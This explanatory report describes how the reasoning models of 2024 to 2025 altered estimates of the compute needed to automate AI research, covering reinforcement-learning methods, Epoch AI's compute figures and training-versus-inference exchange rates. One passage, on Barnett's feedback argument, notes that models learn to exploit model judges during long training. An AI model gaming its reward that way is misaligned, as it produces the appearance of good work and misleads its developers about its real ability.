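# How the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 changed estimates of the compute needed to automate AI research

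## What compute estimates measure and what reasoning models added

A compute estimate for AI research is a forecast of how much computation it takes to train an AI system that can do the work of AI researchers. Forecasters count the computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. They like this method because language models have improved fairly predictably as companies used more FLOP to train them, and because budgets and chip prices are easier to project than scientific ideas. If forecasters know the training requirement, which is the amount of computation needed to train a system with a given ability, and can project the size of future training runs, they can work out when a run will be large enough to produce that ability.

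Reasoning models made this harder. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, the company's existing flagship. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 51% to 77%. Yet Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 most likely took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built from. It is therefore unclear how a forecast stated in training FLOP should change when a model becomes far better at mathematics with little extra training compute.

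### The quantities

Training compute is all the computation that goes into producing a model. Historically, most of it has gone into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, for each token. The usual rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100.

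Training with the same number of FLOP produces more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding better training methods. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by a factor for the quality of the algorithms and call the product effective compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software. If a company using the 2025 software spends $10 million on training, at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, it has 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute on the 2020 scale. A budget ten times larger or chips ten times cheaper would have increased effective compute as much as the better software did.

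The compute-equivalent gain of a new technique is how many times more pre-training compute would be needed to get the same improvement without it. Epoch AI estimates a gain of roughly ten for early reasoning models on mathematics and science tests, with wide uncertainty.

Two other measures cover compute use after training. Test-time compute, also called inference compute per task, is the compute a finished model uses on one task. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens from DeepSeek's model takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a billionth of its pre-training compute. Total running compute is the compute an organisation has for running all copies of a model at once. The distinction matters because people often confuse three parts of a forecast that can change: the training requirement, the date at which somebody meets it, and the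 compute needed to run the resulting system.

### How a reasoning model is made and used

OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, but it published no further details of the method. DeepSeek disclosed more about its model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure first for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1.

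They started from the pre-trained model and gave it questions with checkable answers, along with an instruction to reason first and answer second. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each question. A program marked them, by comparing the final answer of a mathematics problem with the known one or by running a piece of code against test cases. Nobody marked the reasoning in between. Each attempt then received a score relative to the other fifteen:

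score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and that of low-scoring ones less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong gives no signal about correctness, so only questions it solves some of the time are useful.

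DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not asked for this, because longer reasoning with checking and backtracking earned more rewards.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So for R1, the company first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning. It then used the model's good outputs, along with non-reasoning material, for another round of training on examples. A second, shorter round of reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for helpfulness and safety added near the end. In this report, "reasoning training" means this whole later stage of training, and a "reasoning model" is any language model that has been through it.

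Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 was not hugely better at software engineering than the ordinary model built on the same base, a limitation that bears directly on forecasts of automated research. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning in this area because testing a change to a large piece of software takes a long time, which slows the learning down.

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a working text in which it tries approaches, abandons some and checks its steps. Every token takes computation, so a longer chain means more test-time compute, and R1 writes longer chains for harder problems. Users can also raise accuracy by running the model repeatedly on the same problem. OpenAI's o1 model scored 74% on AIME, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

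OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025, free for anyone to download. o3, the successor to o1, came out on 16 April 2025, and OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both reinforcement-learning compute and test-time reasoning by a further order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. According to Noam Brown's 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, o1 thought for seconds and o3 for minutes. An OpenAI model that attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad ran for hours, and by 2026 systems built around such models ran for days or weeks.

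### OpenAI's paired chart

The o1 announcement contained two scatter plots side by side. Both have o1's accuracy on the AIME on the vertical axis, with one attempt per problem. The horizontal axis on the left is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and on the right it is test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so that each equal step along them is a multiplication, and in both plots the dots climb in roughly a straight line. That corresponds to

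accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. If *b* were 20, ten times the compute would add 20 points and a hundred times would add 40. The gains keep coming, but each costs ten times as much as the one before. The line also has to flatten eventually, since no model can score above 100%.

The chart's left-hand axis covers only reasoning training, so it doesn't show what a larger pre-training run would have done. Neither axis gives FLOP figures, and a commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that the two probably cover very different amounts of compute, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on one answer. Each plot also varies only one quantity, so to know how much extra thinking makes up for a given reduction in training, a forecaster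 has to compare the slopes, as the philosopher Toby Ord later did, or find models that reach the same score with different amounts of each.

### Three ways to revise a forecast

Suppose that early in 2024 a forecaster judges that automating AI research takes 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute. The largest training run so far has 10²⁶ FLOP, and the effective compute of the largest run grows tenfold a year, so the forecaster expects automation in 2028. Developers then introduce reasoning training, which has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

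The forecaster can leave the requirement at 10³⁰ and count reasoning training as better software. The largest run then counts as 10²⁷, which leaves three orders of magnitude to go and moves the date to 2027. Open Philanthropy's framework treats all algorithmic progress this way. The method is simple, but it applies one multiplier to an uneven improvement. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding but did not prefer it for some writing tasks, so the right multiplier depends on which tasks matter. Part of the gain also came from longer thinking, and a multiplier on training compute omits the compute this uses. Epoch AI points out that for a very large gain, the equivalent pre-training run would be impossible because there is not enough text in the world.

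A forecaster can count a better algorithm either as lowering the requirement in actual FLOP or as adding effective compute, and Davidson describes the two methods as equivalent. If a run of 10²⁹ FLOP with a new technique does what 10³⁰ did with the old one, the requirement in actual FLOP falls tenfold, but the requirement in effective compute stays the same. To lower a requirement in effective compute, a forecaster needs evidence about the ability itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast from a small research group, shows where such evidence could come from. It sets its requirement by extrapolating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If time horizons grew faster per unit of effective compute than the forecaster had assumed, the extrapolation would reach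 the target with less effective compute, and the requirement would fall.

Suppose such evidence persuades the forecaster in the example that 10²⁹ is enough. The forecast date is again 2027, but for a different reason. A forecaster who makes both changes arrives at 2026, and has counted o1 twice unless the two changes rest on separate evidence.

The more thorough change is to express the requirement as a curve instead of a single number, showing the combinations of training and test-time compute that give equal ability. The idea predates o1. Davidson suggested in 2023 that a training run ten times too small might suffice if the AI had 100 times as long to think. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. But Epoch AI explains in an early-2025 article on reasoning models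 that earlier models gained little from simply writing longer chains of thought. Reasoning training made longer chains useful.

With Davidson's exchange rate, and again 10¹⁸ FLOP to the dollar, the example comes out as follows.

| Forecast | Training requirement (effective FLOP) | Largest run in 2024 (effective FLOP) | Date | Test-time compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ | 2028 | 10¹⁵ FLOP ($0.001) |
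| Same requirement, better software | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ | 2027 | not stated |
| Lower requirement | 10²⁹ | 10²⁶ | 2027 | not stated |
| Curve, little thinking | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ | 2028 | 10¹⁵ FLOP ($0.001) |
| Curve, more thinking | 10²⁹ | 10²⁶ | 2027 | 10¹⁷ FLOP ($0.10) |
| Curve, much more thinking | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 2026 | 10¹⁹ FLOP ($10) |

On the curve, the date depends on how much a buyer will pay per task. It is 2026 at $10 and 2028 at a tenth of a cent. At a million tasks a day, the 2026 system costs $10 million a day to run, so it might exist for some time before anyone could use it to replace a workforce. Brown similarly argues for evaluating models by plotting score against compute or time.

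The drawback is that estimating a curve requires more evidence than estimating a single number. The slope may differ between tasks, and the curve cannot continue at the same rate forever. For example, taking a majority vote among many answers, the simplest way of using test-time compute, stops helping before 100 samples, according to Brown's slides.

### What counts as automated AI research

Forecasts that seem to disagree about compute sometimes predict different achievements. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Using 5% of the company's compute, it must let the company progress as fast without its human coders as it would with those coders and no AI help. The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, was considerably more demanding. That system had to match a company in which every coder was as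 good as the best one, worked 30 times faster, and had 30 copies.

Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them, a skill the group calls research taste. Its Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete, must meet the standard for an Automated Coder and also match the taste of the best human researcher at the company, using 1% of the compute.

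Davidson's report instead measures automation by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can take over, from 20% to 100%, separately for the general economy and for software and hardware research and development. In the report, a task counts as automated only if AI can perform it and there is enough total compute to run AI in place of everyone who now does it.

So some of these definitions already limited how much compute an AI could use to run. An AI that could do all of a company's coding but needed half its chips would not be an Automated Coder, however little training it had taken. For such milestones, extra test-time compute can replace training only within that limit.

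It is also unclear how much of o1's gain on contest mathematics carries over to research. In an early-2025 article, Epoch AI argued that reasoning training works best where a computer can check answers easily, and that much of AI research does not fit because researchers have to run experiments to learn whether an idea works. Epoch AI therefore expected reasoning models not to automate all of AI research within the next few years. This objection applies less to an Automated Coder, since tests can check a good deal of code automatically, than to research taste, where feedback on a choice of experiment may take weeks and a large share of the company's chips.

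## Epoch AI's measurements of reasoning training

To include reasoning models in a compute estimate, a forecaster needs to know how much compute reasoning training uses and how much extra pre-training would have given the same improvement. Companies rarely publish the first number, and nobody can measure the second directly because the extra pre-training never happened. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated both in 2025.

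### How much compute reasoning training used

In May 2025, a month after o3 came out, Josh You of Epoch AI examined how much compute OpenAI had used for reasoning training. OpenAI had given no FLOP figure for o1 or o3, but its video announcement of o3 included a chart of AIME scores against compute, which showed o3 with ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Josh You thinks it almost certainly shows reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25%, which would be very surprising if the axis showed total training compute.

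The chart gives a ratio and not an amount. To guess the amount, Josh You looked at models from more open developers, above all DeepSeek-R1, which scores about as well as o1. Ege Erdil had already estimated R1's reasoning training in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. In simplified form, the calculation is

compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

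The last factor is 6 in pre-training but higher in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10: 2 for writing each token, 6 for the update, and 2 for running a reference copy of the model over the same text, which helps to limit how far each update moves the model. Erdil used 8, with an allowance for DeepSeek's unusually compute-intensive way of looking back over earlier text but none for the reference copy.

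Erdil assumed that R1's reasoning training took 8,000 steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. The model would write about 2 trillion tokens during this training, which would cost around $1 million and take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pre-train R1's base model. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many questions and answers it used per step, so Erdil took those numbers from the company's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty.

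Josh You also looked at two smaller efforts. Nvidia used 140,000 hours of H100 chip time for reinforcement learning on Llama-Nemotron Ultra. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of what Meta used to pre-train the base model. For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft ran only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pre-training. Both models score impressively for so little compute, but they also benefited from earlier training that these figures leave out. Before the reinforcement learning, Nvidia had trained its model on text written by R1, and Microsoft had used text from OpenAI's o3-mini.

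Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also hinted at the scale of reasoning training when he wrote in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." The largest training runs had by then passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Josh You concluded that the reasoning training of o1, and most likely o3, was below that level, though probably not by many orders of magnitude. R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had apparently passed 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI could have used more.

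### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published the missing numbers in September 2025, along with a training cost of $294,000, as Çelebi reported in *DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for $294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs* (2025). Erdil's estimate turned out to be much too high. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives 512 answers per step for R1-Zero, where Erdil had assumed 65,536. The total over training was 5.3 million answers, about 100 times fewer than Erdil's 524 million.

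The answers probably averaged more than 4,000 tokens, since DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and twice that late in training. If the average was between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took between 0.8 × 10²² and 2 × 10²² FLOP. This is 0.2% to 0.6% of the compute used to pre-train the base model, rather than 20%.

Reasoning training accounts for a larger share of chip time than of computation. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours on H800 chips for all of R1's reasoning stages, which added about 5% to the 2.66 million hours that Erdil gives for pre-training. The two shares differ because a model in reinforcement learning writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that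 pre-training runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at 5% to 20%, though their more detailed model puts reinforcement learning as low as 1%. R1-Zero's figures imply 1% to 4%.

The same problem affects the figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which depends on a utilisation of 30%. The table shows how the newer numbers change the three estimates.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Share of pre-training | Recalculated (FLOP) | Reason for the change |
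|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | 20% | about 10²² for R1-Zero | 100 times fewer answers |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1% | 0.25–1 × 10²³ | utilisation of 5–20% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 10 FLOP per parameter per token |

The early reasoning models may have taken even less compute to train than Josh You thought, although this is weak evidence about o1, which was probably a larger model than R1. In a later article co-written with people from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI guessed that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

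Inventing a reasoning model costs more than any of these figures. The $294,000 excludes failed runs, experiments, and the more than $5 million spent on pre-training the base model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

### Why tenfold growth had to slow

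When reasoning training is 1% of a training run's compute, a company can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. A hundredfold increase roughly doubles the total. After that, reasoning training can hardly grow faster than the whole run, which is limited by how many chips the company can afford. From o1 to o3, reasoning training grew at a pace of tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, whereas Epoch AI put the growth of the largest runs at about fourfold a year.

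How long the fast growth could last depends on the gap in compute between reasoning training and the largest training runs. Suppose reasoning training uses 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest run uses 10²⁶. In four months the first grows tenfold and the second about 1.6-fold, so the gap narrows by a factor of 6.3. At that rate, a hundredfold gap closes in ten months and a thousandfold gap in fifteen. Josh You therefore expected the growth rates to converge within about a year. Starting from the lower figure of 10²² FLOP for R1, closing the gap would take twenty months.

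This matters for forecasts because scores rise with the logarithm of compute, at least on the mathematics tests that OpenAI and DeepSeek have plotted. A thousandfold increase in compute is three tenfold steps, while a fourfold increase is 0.6 of one. If the same relationship held, the yearly improvement from larger reasoning training would fall by a factor of five once that training reached the ceiling. A forecaster who extended the trend from o1 to o3 for several years would greatly overestimate the improvement.

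Josh You qualified this argument by saying that most of the progress may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slowed. He added that growth could instead stall before reaching the ceiling if developers could not find or write enough checkable problems of the right difficulty.

### What developers did next

By its own account, xAI reached the ceiling two months after Josh You's article. Its *Grok 4* (2025) announced a model trained with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. At the launch, xAI showed a chart on which Grok 4 had the same amount of pre-training as its predecessor, Grok 3, and about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that, according to the company, reinforcement learning increased tenfold from Grok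 3 to Grok 4.

These claims are roughly consistent. If pre-training counts as 1 unit, Grok 3 had 0.1 units of reinforcement learning and Grok 4 had 1, so total training compute rose from 1.1 to 2 units, or 1.8-fold. R&D World quotes Elon Musk, xAI's owner, as saying that training grew by an order of magnitude from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which fits these figures only if he meant reinforcement learning alone. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would take the total from 2 units to 11. A company whose total training compute grows fourfold a year would need about fifteen months to get there, whereas the step from o1 to o3 took four months.

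It is unclear whether xAI's chart compares FLOP or chip time. If it compares chip time, and reinforcement learning used the chips half as efficiently as pre-training did, then reinforcement learning made up a third of Grok 4's FLOP rather than half. Outside estimates don't help much. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* gives 246 million H100-hours and $490 million for all of training, but these figures come largely from xAI's statements, which Epoch AI calls vague.

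Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, on a smaller model. In its illustration, new reasoning techniques could let a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. OpenAI could in principle have kept the larger model or done far more post-training, but either would have required experiments and training data that it had no time to prepare because competitors were close behind. The shortage of time and data therefore slowed the growth of training compute before the supply of chips did.

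GPT-5 also shows a weakness in forecasts based on the largest training run, which is that the company with the largest run did not necessarily have the best model. Epoch AI points out that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest run grew about fivefold a year.

Later disclosures from the coding company Cursor go further than xAI's. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model and spent more compute on post-training than had gone into pre-training. *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own later training accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, or almost six times what went into the base model. Cursor could do this partly because it started from an open model by the Chinese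 company Moonshot AI and did not pay for the pre-training. Cursor said it was training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

There is still no good public figure for the growth of reasoning training at the largest developers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the laboratories as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" and credit this for major gains in ability. This is consistent with continued growth, but they give no figure for it. The more recent entries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its research that runs to November 2026, cover chips, data centres and spending, not reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which suggests how fast the upper limit on reasoning training is rising. A company could scale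 its training faster than this for a while by shifting chips from experiments to its final training run, but if that run takes 10% of its research compute, the shift can increase the run's compute at most tenfold, and only once.

### How much pre-training reasoning replaced

In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training, mainly by comparing o1 with GPT-4o.

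Epoch AI took several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and plotted each model's score on a test against its pre-training compute. It then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens as scores approach the maximum, to these points. It used the curve to find the pre-training compute that corresponds to a reasoning model's score. Dividing this by the actual training compute of the ordinary model gives the gain.

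A simple sigmoid has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log₁₀ *C* − *m*)))

where *C* is pre-training compute, *m* is the value of log₁₀ *C* at which a model scores 50%, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. If the ordinary model lies exactly on the curve, the gain is

gain = 10^((*L*₁ − *L*₀) / *k*)

where *L* is the log-odds of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), for the reasoning model (*L*₁) and the ordinary one (*L*₀). In Epoch AI's own tests, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1-high, which is o1 set to think for longest, scored 77%. The log-odds rise from −0.08 to 1.21. Ho and Berg found a gain of roughly 9 for this pair, which in the simplified formula corresponds to a *k* of about 1.35.

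Ho and Berg repeated the exercise with two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, and with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of around 10. They thought reasoning training was plausibly a larger improvement on these tests than the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

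Customers can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's long thinking on and off, which helped Ho and Berg separate the effects of training and test-time compute. With thinking off, any gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet should come from training. The further gain from switching it on should come from the extra test-time compute. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each, not 5.

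### How far to trust the tenfold figure

Longer answers account for part of the gain even when thinking is off. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies this by another 10 to 20. The full improvement therefore took 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Some of the share that Ho and Berg attribute to training may belong to test-time compute, and Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that longer thinking accounts for most of the improvement. A model's gain also grows with the number of tokens the user allows, so "tenfold" means little without the amount of thinking used.

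Ho and Berg also fitted their curves as though only compute had changed between models. But newer models had better algorithms and data too, which made scores rise faster than compute alone would have. The curves therefore understate how much extra compute an improvement would take, and Ho and Berg warn that their estimates may be too low for this reason. If the true *k* in the example were 0.9 rather than 1.35, the gain would be 27 instead of 9.

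The pairing of models could introduce an error in the opposite direction. If the reasoning model started from a better base than the ordinary model it is compared with, the method counts that improvement as an effect of reasoning training. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and o3 may have come from the newer GPT-4.1. Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which could include improvements unrelated to reasoning. Even DeepSeek's fully documented models don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek had trained V3, the ordinary model, partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

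High scores also make the estimate fragile. With a *k* of 1.35, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 7% more compute, but going from 95% to 96% corresponds to about 50% more. o1-high scored 95% on MATH level 5, so luck on a few questions could change its estimated gain considerably. The results also look noisy because OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain but still see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some tests. That seems right, since the data can rule out almost no effect of reasoning training on mathematics and science questions but can't distinguish a gain of 5 from one of 30.

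### From test scores to research

A larger difficulty is that nobody has measured how much reasoning training improves performance on AI research. Tests for language models mostly use short questions with answers that a program can mark, and reasoning training works best on such questions. R1's gains over V3 were uneven. The AIME score rose from 39% to 80% and the programming contest rating from 1134 to 2029, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing real faults in existing software, rose only from 42% to 49%.

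The training compute needed to automate AI research depends heavily on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Suppose an AI needs 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute to write research code and 10³⁰ to choose good experiments. A tenfold gain that applies only to coding would let a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP write the code, but full automation would still need 10³⁰. The average gain across many tests would not show that the requirement for full automation was unchanged.

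Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI based his doubts about automating research on the resources needed for feedback. A program could mark each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts with little compute. If each attempt were instead a research idea that took 100 chip-hours to test, the tests alone would take roughly 530 million chip-hours, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. Developers therefore could not simply repeat DeepSeek's method with experiments in place of mathematics problems. Using a model to judge the ideas would take less compute, but DeepSeek found that models learn to exploit such judges if training goes on too long, so it limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps.

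Some of the gains from reasoning training do transfer to other kinds of task. Ho and Berg compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models across Epoch AI's collection of tests and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests, but a rise of more than five percentage points on most of the others. xAI said it had extended Grok 4's checkable training problems from mathematics and code to many more fields. Josh You noted that o3 was much better than o1 at the longer software tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. These tasks are closer to what a research engineer does. However, compute forecasts depend on the size of the gain, and a five-point rise on a test does not show that the gain is tenfold.

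The tenfold figure is therefore better evidence about the effective compute of existing models, on some tasks, than about the training compute needed to automate research, which neither study estimates. Where the gain applies, it equals about 20 months of growth in training runs at fourfold a year. It also dates from a time when reasoning training used almost no compute compared with pre-training. By Grok 4, reasoning training made up perhaps half of the total, so a tenfold gain over pre-training alone would be only a fivefold gain per FLOP of total training compute. A forecaster who adds the compute used for reasoning training to the total and then multiplies by ten counts part of the improvement twice.

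## Toby Ord's exchange rates between training and thinking longer

Forecasters who count test-time compute as a substitute for training compute need an exchange rate between the two, which is how much longer a model must think to make up for a given cut in its training. Researchers had estimated such rates for game programs and language models before o1. In October 2025 Toby Ord of the University of Oxford combined their estimates with OpenAI's o1 chart and concluded that reasoning training would soon become too expensive to scale much further.

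### Estimates from before o1

The oldest of these estimates comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through possible continuations before each move. The compute spent looking ahead is test-time compute, and an experimenter can change it without retraining the network. Jones trained about 200 networks, saved copies at many stages of training, and varied how many positions a selection of them could examine per move, from 1 to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well.

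Jones was surprised that looking ahead, which takes so little compute, could so easily replace training. Jones suggested that this is because looking ahead only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

In July 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI extended the question to language models in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They examined five techniques. The results for one of them, repeated sampling, depend heavily on how easy the answers are to check. The table shows how each technique trades training compute against inference compute, in orders of magnitude.

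| Technique | What it involves | Trade at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 more training saves 0.7 of test-time compute |
| Pruning | Deleting the least important parameters and retraining | 0.7 more training saves about 1 of test-time compute |
| Tree search in Hex | Looking further ahead | 1.6 more test-time compute saves 1 of training |
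| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Writing many programs and submitting only ten | 1.45 more test-time compute saves 1 of training |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Writing programs until one passes the tests | up to 6 more test-time compute saves 4 of training |
| Chain of thought | Writing out intermediate steps | no estimate |

Overtraining and pruning only save test-time compute, so they can't lower a training requirement. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut one kind of compute about tenfold in exchange for increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, they thought developers could cut training compute about 100-fold by using 100 to 1,000 times more test-time compute. This is a better rate than in Tom Davidson's 2023 report, where thinking 100 times longer made up for a tenfold cut in training.

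The much larger trade applies to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing code that must pass automatic tests or proving theorems in a formal language. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in this estimate, because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and because accuracy on an easier set of mathematics problems stopped rising after enough attempts. Still, they said the trade mattered for forecasts, because human-level AI might need much less training compute if each use of it took more compute. Epoch AI later included such a trade as a setting in GATE, its model of AI and the economy.

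These rates all compare proportional changes, but training a model takes far more compute than generating a token. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10¹¹ to write a token. Suppose its developer had trained it with a tenth of the compute and used 30 times as much on each token. The developer would save 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP in training and use about 9 × 10¹² more per token, so it would use less compute overall until the model had generated about 30 billion tokens. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example of 300 million users who each request 1,000 tokens a day, the saving would be gone in two and a half hours. The same trade is excellent, however, for a company that wants a few thousand hard problems solved. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to sell versions that take little compute to run and to reserve more capable, compute-intensive ones for internal work, possibly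 including AI research.

### Why the trade runs out

On a chart of training compute against test-time compute, a curve of equal ability slopes in the middle, where more of one kind of compute makes up for less of the other. Towards the ends it runs almost parallel to the axes, forming an L, because extra thinking eventually stops making up for less training, and extra training eventually stops reducing the thinking that the task requires. The second limit is easy to understand in Hex, where a program has to examine at least one position however much it was trained.

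Repeated attempts show how the other arm arises. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each try needs roughly *N* = 0.7 / *p* tries for an even chance of success. A model with a 10% success rate needs 7 tries, and one with a 1% success rate needs 69. If a tenfold cut in training causes that drop, ten times as many tries make up for it. But on a harder problem, the same cut might reduce the success rate from 10% to one in a million, and the weaker model would then need 700,000 tries. If the cut reduces the rate to zero, no number of tries will help.

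Making more attempts also requires a way to recognise the right answer. When the system can submit only a few of its attempts, it sometimes picks the wrong ones, and writing more eventually stops improving performance. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a related result in a simplified mathematical model where a reward function selects one of several candidate answers. With a good reward function and an easy enough task, generating more candidates helps more than adding training data, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

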